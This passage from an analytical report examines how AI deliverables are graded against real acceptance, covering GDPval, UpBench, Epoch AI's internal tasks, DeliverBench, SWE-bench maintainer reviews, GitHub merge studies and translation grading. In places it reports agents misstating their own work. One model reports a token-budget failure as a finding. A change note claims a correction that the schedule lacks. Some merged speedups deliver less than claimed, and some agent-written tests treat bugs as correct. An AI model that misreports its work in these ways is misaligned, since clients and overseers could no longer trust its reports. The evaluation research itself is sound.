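The first GDPval results are now out of date. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came top in OpenAI's test, winning or tying against the professional 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

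These totals depend on how one counts ties. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, while GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting had 50% wins and 21% ties. The two are 3 points apart if ties count as successes and 10 points apart if they don't. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's version. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark shows only wins by default.

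OpenAI has since moved away from comparing its models with professionals. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) gives scores on GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, instead of a win-or-tie rate. In September, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that GDPval was missing from GPT-6 Astra's launch materials.

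GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks players by their results against each other. In the version that Brand and Burnham described, an AI model judged the outputs, and the comparisons included no work by professionals. Claude Opus 5.5 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866 points, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual Elo formula, a lead of 266 points means winning about 82% of comparisons, but the ratings don't measure whether either model's work is fit for an employer to use.

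### Why a win or a tie isn't acceptance

A win-or-tie rate has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a deliverable can lose to an excellent professional's version and still be one a client would gladly accept.

In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues report evidence on how often this happens. They sampled deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost and asked other specialists how serious each failure was. About 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About 26% were bad and unfit for use. Roughly 48%, the largest group, were acceptable but weaker than the professional's version. For the remaining 23%, the new graders preferred GPT-5's version.

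These figures allow a rough estimate of the acceptance rate. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If the sample was typical of the other 61% of its deliverables, about 71% of those would be usable, or 43% of all deliverables. If all the wins were also fit for use, the hypothetical acceptance rate would be about 82%, more than twice the published score. The assumption about the wins is generous, because nobody rated them for fitness. But the gap is large enough to show that "as good as a professional" and "good enough to use" are very different standards.

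The score also depends on the professional work used for comparison. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, a Z.ai model, on the 220 public tasks and compared its work first with that of experts working alone, then with that of experts who had used AI. GLM 5.2 won or tied about half as often against the experts who had used AI, although its own work was the same. A client who never sees the expert's version would have no reason to judge GLM 5.2's work differently.

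Their judge was an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and may have favored work that AI had helped to produce. On 32 comparisons that human experts also graded, its verdict on whether GLM 5.2 had lost matched theirs 23 times. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 85%, so the halving is best read as a large effect of uncertain size.

GDPval's briefs are also more detailed than many that real clients write. Specialists rated 89% of its public tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Clients who don't know the field will often leave out such details.

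### Looks and accuracy

The early GDPval results suggest that presentation mattered a lot to specialists. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher overall than GPT-5. Claude stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, which included following instructions and getting calculations right.

The results also varied by type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude won 14% of the time when the deliverable was plain text, against 22% for GPT-5. With PDFs, Excel files and PowerPoint presentations, Claude's win rate was between 45% and 48%. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the tasks that end in plain text come from different occupations than those that end in slides. Some of the plain-text tasks may be harder for Claude, so the gap doesn't show that Claude won on looks alone.

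According to their written justifications, the specialists most often rejected GPT-5's work because of formatting errors. The other three models analysed, including Claude, lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. So the specialists did mark Claude down for substance, but they also rejected GPT-5 deliverables that may have been accurate because the pages looked wrong.

An experiment with GPT-5 gives a cleaner test, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its deliverables for correctness, convert each page to an image to inspect the layout, and avoid unusual characters and excess words. The share of runs in which GPT-5 inspected its own pages rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the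 win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

The published prompt is mostly about appearance. Its five mandatory checks before submission cover converting pages to images, looking at them, running automatic layout tests, matching the deliverable to the instructions, and making sure that the right files open. None requires GPT-5 to redo a calculation or verify a source. Most of the 5 points therefore probably came from better presentation, and some from following instructions that GPT-5 would otherwise have missed.

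Removing the black squares improves a report, since any client would send back one covered in them. But as with the Remote Labor Index's critic, the same repair also helps a report with a wrong total on page six to pass.

If the prompt's layout instructions could remove 5 points of GPT-5's deficit, some of what remained of Claude's early lead may also have come from presentation. Researchers could test this by putting both models' content into the same template and asking the specialists again. This is easy for plain text and possible with some work for spreadsheets and slides.

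### Nobody followed up the accepted work

Neither study can establish whether work that its graders approved later proved right. In the MIT survey this is unavoidable, because the hotel is fictional. A worker can check that a rota respects the 12-hour rest rule, but the rota will never be used, so nobody can find out whether it leaves the front desk short of staff at the weekend. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that a finished answer may be an imperfect proxy for doing the job well, but they expect this to add noise to their estimates without biasing them much. That seems too optimistic if workers miss real faults more often than they see faults that aren't there, because missed faults raise the acceptance rate.

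GDPval's tasks are closer to real work, but nobody put the AI versions to use. The follow-up on GPT-5 also looked only at its losses. A second group of specialists overturned 23% of those, which showed that the first group had often been too harsh. Patwardhan and colleagues report no similar review of the wins, which would have shown how often the first group had been too kind. With agreement at 71%, such a review would surely have overturned some wins.

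The unreviewed wins matter more when a client plans to use the work without checking it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time AI could save if a specialist reviewed each deliverable and redid the task whenever it fell short. A professional needs 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, the review takes 109, and 61% of the time the specialist has to do the task anyway:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

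That is a saving of 11%. The review takes more than a quarter as long as doing the work would, so skipping it is very attractive. Doing so would cut the cost of a task from $361 to less than a dollar.

Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. On their figures, if 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, then about 1.8% of all its deliverables were. Even if the merely bad deliverables cost nothing, a client who used everything unread would lose the whole saving if the average catastrophe cost about $20,000. A wrong diagnosis can easily cost more than that. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models presumably make such mistakes less often, but we can't tell how much less often from a win-or-tie rate of 84.9%.

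A few GDPval tasks could be checked against what actually happened. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the benchmark's tasks ask for a view of a period that is now in the past, such as an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025. They list this as a flaw because a model with web access can look up what happened. But a model with no web access and no training data from 2025 could write the analysis as a forecast. Specialists could grade competing forecasts without looking anything up, and actual energy prices would then show whether they had preferred the more accurate ones.

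## Acceptance as a checklist: UpBench and Epoch AI's own tasks

The graders in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index formed their judgements while looking at the work. A client can also write down the conditions for acceptance in advance, as a rubric. Mazeika and colleagues tried this for the Remote Labor Index before choosing an overall judgement, but Upwork and Epoch AI both kept their rubrics. Upwork had freelancers write the criteria from job posts, while Epoch AI applied the standard it sets for its own employees.

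### From job post to checklist

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Upwork's test, uses 322 jobs that human freelancers completed on the site and clients paid for. All are simple, clearly described, fixed-price jobs with a single payment. They include 91 jobs in engineering and architecture and 51 in accounting and consulting, so the set covers some of the expert work that the Remote Labor Index leaves out.

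Experienced freelancers read each job post and its attachments and wrote 5 to 20 criteria, each with one of four labels:

- **Critical:** the deliverable must meet this to be acceptable.
- **Important:** the deliverable should meet this.
- **Optional:** this would be nice to have.
- **Pitfall:** the deliverable must avoid this, for example a factual error.

A job counts as complete only if the deliverable passes every critical and important criterion. That rule leaves out the pitfalls, although the freelancers' instructions make avoiding them a condition of acceptance. Taken literally, the rule would count a report with a factual error as complete.

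The instructions were to write criteria that anyone could check in a minute or two, with "Must contain between 90-120 words" as a good example and "Work is of professional quality" as a bad one. The resulting criteria tend to cover things that are easy to see. When Yi and colleagues grouped them by topic, the largest group (18%) concerned the deliverable's format and required contents, and the next largest (8%) concerned the rows and columns of spreadsheets.

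The freelancers who wrote the criteria did not see the original deliverable or the client's messages, so they worked mainly from what the client had asked for. A list written this way for Anna's tax memo would probably leave out the August 2027 deadline. Surge AI's list included the deadline because tax experts wrote the list from their knowledge of the law. A checklist can therefore reflect the client's standard or a specialist's, depending on who writes it.

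Freelancers also graded the work, marking each criterion as a pass or a fail, with comments. They could skip a criterion if they lacked the tools or skills to judge it. If a job can count as complete despite skipped criteria, the standard leaves out the qualities hardest to judge. Yi and colleagues matched graders to jobs by field, but only within two broad groups, one of which combined accounting with translation, marketing, writing and office support. They did not measure how often two graders would agree.

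### First and second attempts

When an attempt failed, the agent could receive the grader's comments on each criterion and try again.

| Model | Complete at first attempt | Complete after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

These are 2025 models with few tools and no web access, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The scores are still far above the 2.5% that the best agent achieved on the Remote Labor Index in autumn 2025, probably because Yi and colleagues picked simpler jobs.

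The completion rate rose by 11 to 14 percentage points when agents retried failed jobs with feedback. Some of those retries would have passed without feedback, but Yi and colleagues did not run any that way for comparison. Gemini and GPT-5 passed about the same share of retries as of first attempts, which is what repetition alone would produce if all the jobs were equally hard. The failed jobs were presumably harder than average, so the feedback probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much.

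The second attempt was also graded on the same criteria that the comments had addressed. In Yi and colleagues' pseudocode, the agent has the rubric from the start, whereas a freelancer on Upwork sees only the job post. UpBench therefore measures whether an agent can satisfy criteria it has read. Even so, about four in five retried jobs failed again after a person had explained what was wrong.

### Nine criteria out of ten

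Suppose a client orders a spreadsheet of 200 sales contacts, and the rubric has ten criteria. Working email addresses are critical, colour-coding by region is optional, and the other eight criteria are important. One agent guesses every address from the person's name and company but meets the other nine criteria. Another supplies working addresses and omits only the colour-coding, so it also meets nine.

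| Grading rule | Guessed addresses | No colour-coding |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, all criteria equal | 90% | 90% |
| Partial credit, critical criterion counts five times | 64% | 93% |
| At least 95% of criteria, as in DAYJOB | Fail | Fail |
| All critical and important criteria, as in UpBench | Fail | Complete |

Plain partial credit gives the two sheets the same score, although the client can't use the first to email anyone. Weighting the critical criterion helps (9/14 against 13/14), but 64% still suggests that the first sheet is mostly usable. UpBench's all-or-nothing rule fails the first sheet and passes the second, as the client would. This result depends heavily on the labels, though. If the freelancer had marked colour-coding as important, the second sheet would have failed too.

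All-or-nothing grading also magnifies graders' mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of criteria. A faultless deliverable with ten required criteria would then pass 0.98^10, or about 82%, of the time. With partial credit, the same deliverable would score 98% on average. Partial credit also shows progress better. An agent that improves from meeting two of the ten criteria to meeting nine scores zero both times under all-or-nothing grading.

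Partial credit doesn't reflect how much work it would take to fix a deliverable. Someone could add the missing colours in five minutes, but replacing 200 guessed addresses means doing most of the job again. For this reason, Yi and colleagues report both kinds of score, using the partial score to record near misses that might still be usable.

### Epoch AI grades work it would use itself

Epoch AI tested AI agents on its own tasks, so its graders, unlike UpBench's, belonged to the organisation that would have used the deliverables. Its researcher Anson Ho describes a first attempt, made in February, in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He gave agents three pieces of work and asked whether he would want to use what they produced, and all three failed.

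One task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model that Epoch AI had published. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. A client commissioning such a site for the first time would not have had an original to compare it with, as Ho did. For another task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article and revised it twice in response to about forty comments. The result was readable, but it had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start from scratch.

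In October, Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each of the six models had about the same background information as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account. They got one attempt per task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Instead, it would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision.

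Simple arithmetic shows why these two results are compatible. If a task has ten criteria and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 0.65^10, or 1.3%, of the time. At 90% per criterion, it will meet all ten 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Real faults tend to cluster, which would make the rise less abrupt. Even so, the average rubric score can rise for years while the amount of work a client would accept barely changes, and then a few more points can increase that amount substantially.

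Hong and colleagues add that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could generate, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then mistakenly reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities, an error that many clients would miss.

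A client without technical knowledge could easily accept that report, which has a clear result and a number to support it. The report would also meet a criterion that it state its main findings. Catching the error would require a criterion about the token budget, or a grader who wondered why so many answers were missing. Epoch AI runs such experiments itself, so the client was also a specialist. That makes its rejections more trustworthy than an ordinary client's, but less typical.

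Epoch AI tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to 17 November. The report found that neither of these models met the standard for employees, and nor did four others. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale.

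Basic charts were an exception in the October exercise. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the evaluation. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work, which is better evidence of acceptance than a score because the organisation relies on the charts.

If Epoch AI removes each task that AI learns to do acceptably, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI still fails, however much work the organisation has handed over. A running count of removed tasks would show this progress, which the headline result leaves out. The evidence is also limited to 11 tasks at one research organisation.

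### Written criteria or an overall judgement

Work can meet every criterion on a list and still look unprofessional. Epoch AI asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style. Fable included so much information that Hong and colleagues thought the graphic failed to communicate, while an Epoch AI designer produced a clean, simple chart for the same task. UpBench's instructions recommend a criterion that all charts have titles, axis labels and sources, which a cluttered chart could easily meet. Its graders could not have marked the chart down for clutter, because they were told to judge "contract compliance, not work quality beyond the stated criteria". Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't fully capture taste and polish, which influence real clients.

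Checklists can also miss more serious faults. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, this version checks every deliverable against the source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination, an invented statement that matters to the task, gets no credit. The extra check is necessary because nobody can write a criterion for every false statement an agent might invent.

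An advantage of written criteria is that a report's appearance is less likely to sway the grade. Whether a schedule adds up to the right total doesn't depend on how the report looks. The specialists in GDPval, by contrast, gave an overall preference, and formatting was their most common reason for rejecting GPT-5's work. If two graders disagree about a total, a third person can open the file and check it, which isn't possible when they disagree about what an imaginary manager would think.

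This advantage applies only to criteria that test substance. Another of UpBench's recommended criteria is that a report includes five strategic recommendations "with supporting rationale". Five bad recommendations with fluent reasons could pass. Counting the recommendations is easy, but to decide whether a reason supports one, a grader has to rely on the kind of impression that the checklist was supposed to avoid.

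The best approach is probably to use both methods and report the results separately. Specialists would write criteria for the facts and calculations that a client can't check, and someone in the client's position would judge the work as a whole. If the client rejected a deliverable that passed the criteria, researchers could look for what the criteria had missed. If the client accepted work that failed them, that would be a likely false acceptance.

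### Whether the files agree with one another

Clients often receive a folder of files, and each file can pass its own checks while contradicting another. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 11 projects reconstructed from real materials with 13 experts, in fields such as finance, auditing and drug safety. Each project has 6 to 21 subtasks. The agent builds on its own earlier files while new documents and client comments arrive.

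An automated judge grades every subtask, then grades the final package on the quality of the files, their consistency with one another and whether the recipient could use the package as a whole. The final score is a compromise between the two kinds of grading. It gives weighted partial credit, so small faults lose only a few points, but certain fatal failures reduce it to zero regardless of the other marks.

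All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on their subtasks. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 79.8 on subtasks and 65.0 on final packages. On one financial due diligence project, its subtasks averaged 88.4 and its final package scored 54.6.

Contradictions between files explain only part of this gap. The final evaluation is also a different test, because it reuses less than a third of the subtask criteria, adds new ones and applies the fatal failures. Liu and colleagues also scored agreement between files separately from the quality of the files themselves. The systems scored between 50.9 and 73.0 for agreement but only between 38.1 and 65.7 for quality, so faults within files were apparently the bigger problem.

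Contradictions can be easy to overlook, though. In the due diligence project, new feedback reduced a payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 recorded the correct amount in its change note but left the old one in the schedule used for the calculations. A client who read the note would assume that the agent had made the correction.

In an audit project, all seven systems met the four criteria on responding to a reviewer's concerns, so a rubric with only those criteria would have passed them all. But only four systems passed the check on carrying the changes through to the other affected files, and only one passed the check that a reader could trace the changes across the package.

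Liu and colleagues found that the automated judge agreed with experts on 93.3% of 478 criteria. If the disagreements fell at random, the judge would match the experts on all ten criteria of a deliverable only about half the time. An all-or-nothing verdict from such a judge would therefore be risky. An average would be less affected, because errors in both directions partly cancel out. The comparison also covered only work by GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to the same model family as the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna.

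Files can agree with each other and still be unusable or wrong. Claude Opus 5's package for a forensic investigation scored 100 for agreement but 60 for readiness, partly because it didn't explain clearly enough how the report should move from review to release. Files can also agree because they all repeat the same unsupported figure. A grader has to trace the figure back to the original documents to catch this.

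## Code that passes its tests and whether maintainers would merge it

Researchers can test code automatically by running it, which they can't do with most other deliverables. They can then compare the test results with a client's verdict on the same work.

Someone who wants to change the code in a project's repository opens a pull request, which shows the lines they would add and remove. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, can ask for revisions, close the request or merge it, which makes the change part of the project. Here the pull request is the deliverable, the maintainer is the client and a merge is acceptance. Most projects also have a test suite, a set of small programs that each run part of the code and check the result.

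SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, grades models by tests alone. It has 500 problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Two groups of tests then run on the patched code. The first group failed before the programmers' fix and should now pass. The second group passed before the fix and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

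### Maintainers review patches that passed

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, and gave a reason for each refusal.

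METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The blinding matters because people may judge code differently when they know an AI wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. The blinding was imperfect, since AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a patch the project had already merged.

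The maintainers would have merged only about a third to a half as many AI patches as passed the tests. But they accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their own projects had merged. METR treats 68% as the ceiling and divides each model's merge rate by it, so 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the models' merge rates were 24 percentage points lower than their test pass rates.

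The low ceiling partly reflects differences of opinion about final details. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR counted every patch that met this threshold as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores, so differences over final details can't explain the whole gap.

The adjusted figures are less certain than METR's confidence intervals suggest, because the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the ceiling. The ceiling is based on only 47 human patches, so its true value could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would adjust a merge rate of 34% to anywhere from 43% to 63%. Dividing by the ceiling also gives the share of sound patches only if maintainers never accept an unsound one. The ceiling is s in the earlier formula, the acceptance rate for sound work. If A is 34%, s is 68%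 and maintainers accept 10% of unsound patches, the sound share is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, whereas dividing by the ceiling gives 50%.

METR sorted the refusals into three main groups:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't properly solve the problem, or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** it damages another part of the project.
- **Code quality:** it is too wordy, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

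A more complete test suite might have caught the first two groups of faults, but the tests were never meant to detect the third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its patches passed without properly solving the problem. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

The tests were rarely too strict. METR had maintainers review the 31 patches that had failed the tests, which covered 27 problems, and they would have accepted a failed patch for only one problem. The benchmark's errors therefore mostly overstate the models' ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes when the tests judge its work, but only on tasks that take 8 minutes when maintainers judge it.

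The size of the gap depends on the project and perhaps on the reviewer. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person did all the pytest reviews, so the gap there may be larger because the patches were worse or because that reviewer was stricter.

The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, no longer measured the best models' coding ability, because of flawed tests and because models may have seen the answers in training (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). The results are therefore better evidence of what tests miss than of how many of a current model's patches maintainers would reject.

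METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) looks more closely at what the tests missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. Of those four, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not correctly implement the main function.

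The sample is tiny and the reviewers were not maintainers, but the result suggests that the later study was lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The staff also estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing requests mergeable, while the original tasks took an average of 1.3 hours. A rejected patch can therefore still save a maintainer time, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure.

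### Clients who can read the work

Maintainers are unusual clients because they can judge the code itself as well as what it appears to do. They are specialists, as Epoch AI was when it tested agents on its own research tasks, and inspecting the changed lines is part of their job. They also have to maintain the code after merging it, so they refuse patches over code quality. A person who only uses the program would have no reason to object to a working patch that copies 50 lines from elsewhere in the project, but someone may later have to fix the same bug in two places.

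A maintainer can revert a bad merge, which removes the change from the project, whereas Anna can't undo the sale of her condo if her tax memo was wrong. Being able to revert makes a mistaken merge less harmful and may make some maintainers more willing to merge.

METR's maintainers had the expertise and inspected the work, but they would not face the consequences of accepting it, because the patches went into private copies of the repositories. They earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and the bonus might have encouraged them to look for faults. Real merges avoid these artificial conditions but have other problems.

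### Merging on GitHub

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, labels many pull requests with the agent that wrote them. Most studies of real merges use *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) analysed the pull requests in this dataset from repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They date from December 2024 to July 2025. The merge rates below are calculated from his counts, and the last column covers merged requests that he could track for 90 days.

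| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Revert found within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| Humans | 4,027 | 76.4% | 11.5% |

The merge column is not a ranking of the agents, because people choose which agent gets which task and repositories differ greatly in how they treat agents. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while repositories that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The type of problem and the presence of tests or attached measurements made no detectable difference to acceptance.

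The maintainers' decisions weren't arbitrary. Qi and colleagues gave an AI judge 40 pairs of fixes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. Without being told the outcomes, the judge picked the merged fix 33 times, usually because it was easier to read and added less new machinery.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Other AI systems did much of the reviewing that took place, and the paper's counts imply that a person helped review only about 16% of all the requests. In repositories that also had human-written requests, people helped review about 30% of agents' requests and 31% of people's, so a lack of human review is not unique to AI code.

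A developer may also have read the code in the agent's interface before opening the pull request, which would leave no record. But *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that the median time from opening to merging was 0.03 hours, or about two minutes, for agents' performance fixes, compared with 2.65 hours for people's. Some of these merges may be little better as evidence than an Upwork payment that goes through because the client never responded.

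A merge can also follow several rounds of repair, so it isn't always acceptance in the strict sense. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined 3,940 merged requests by four agents and found that only 54% consisted entirely of changes marked as the agent's own. The true share may be higher because some agent changes carry no mark, but merge rates still include some work that people finished.

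Rejections are ambiguous too. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) describes a case from .NET, the company's software platform, in which an engineer asked Copilot to make the program reject a certain kind of search pattern. Copilot did this competently but had to change existing tests, and from those tests the engineer learned that the old behaviour was deliberate. He was glad to know this and closed the pull request.

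Maintainers of that repository merged 67.9% of the Copilot pull requests they decided on, compared with 87.1% of those from Microsoft staff. The Copilot rate was 38.1% before the team first set up the agent's working environment properly and 69% afterwards.

### After the merge

Few merged pull requests need a fix soon after merging, but those written by agents need one more often than those written by people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for later pull requests that fixed a fault in a merged one within 30 days, using an AI judge that they had checked against human reviewers. They found such a fix for 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests. Within the same repositories and period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

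The 4.5% is a minimum because it leaves out later repairs, repairs made in other files and, above all, faults that nobody has noticed. In the .NET repository, Copilot correctly fixed a decoding error that occurred when the input contained spaces and there was little room for the output, and the team merged the fix. The developer who had reported the error later realised that it had other variations, reopened the issue and wrote a further fix. If he hadn't thought of them, the merge would have looked like a complete success.

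Revert rates depend heavily on how researchers count reverts. Kraishan searched the history of each request's most-changed file for messages that mention a revert, so he may have counted reverts of other people's changes to that file. Microsoft searched for reverts that named the original request and found 3 among 535 merged Copilot requests (0.6%) and 33 among 4,251 others (0.8%). For human work, Kraishan's rate is about 14 times Microsoft's. Most of that gap probably comes from the counting method, though the repositories also differ.

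The evidence on security is mixed. Kraishan found risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, though its pull requests were also much larger. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged some changes that a security scanner flagged, with no visible discussion of security.

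Other researchers track how long merged lines last before someone changes them. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that agents' lines lasted about as long as people's but had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reran this and four other published designs on their own data. A single change of method was enough to alter each result, and the finding about corrective changes depended on how the researchers classified the reason for a change. Even a perfect measure of survival would be weak evidence of soundness, because a faulty line can survive for years if nobody notices the fault.

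The most direct way to find such faults is to run the accepted work again. Qi and colleagues did this for 30 merged performance fixes, all of which had changed a test:

| Result when run again | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Improved less than the agent claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain, or worse than before | 9 |

Twelve of the 30 therefore failed to deliver what the maintainers had accepted. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 25% to 58%. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover. Some of those changes may be harmless, but neither the tests nor the merge could show that.

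Even a specialist maintainer can't verify a speedup without measuring it. Devin opened a pull request to Cal.com, a scheduling service, and claimed to have cut a calculation from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new speed test, and another approved the request. They merged it 1.1 hours after it opened, and nobody reported running the comparison again. The .NET team, by contrast, refuses to merge any performance change without measurements, and has instructed Copilot to request them from a separate benchmarking tool.

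Tests are a weaker check when the agent that wrote the code also writes them. About 66% of the lines Copilot added to the .NET repository were test code, and Microsoft warns that the agent can write tests that treat an existing bug as correct behaviour. Such tests pass while the bug remains and fail when someone fixes it.

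## Lay and specialist graders judging the same work

The maintainers who reviewed pull requests could read the code before accepting it. Clients often can't check a deliverable that closely, which may be why they hired someone. Researchers have measured how much this matters by giving the same work to specialists and to lay graders, who have no professional training in the field. Most of these experiments used short texts, such as a translated passage or a reply to a patient, so they are better evidence of which faults people notice than of how often a client would accept a whole project.

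### A crowd that liked every translation

The longest record comes from machine translation, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly competition since 2006 and relies on people to score the entries. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had texts from the 2020 competition judged again, using ten translations for each of two language pairs, some by people and the rest by machines. Crowd workers scored each segment from 0 to 6, where 4 meant that most of the meaning survived and 6 was perfect. Professional translators used the same scale without knowing where each translation came from.

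| English to German | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Reworded human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd and the professionals nearly agreed about the best translation but disagreed about the weak ones, which the crowd scored almost as highly as the best. The crowd's average scores for the ten versions all fell within half a point of each other, while the professionals' spanned almost two points. Clients who graded like this crowd would therefore accept weak translations nearly as often as good ones, so f would be close to s in the formula for the acceptance rate.

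The crowd scored a machine translation highest for Chinese to English and ranked one of the two human translations seventh. A separate group of professionals, who marked individual errors and weighted them by severity, ranked the human translations first for both language pairs, as did the professionals who used the 0–6 scale.
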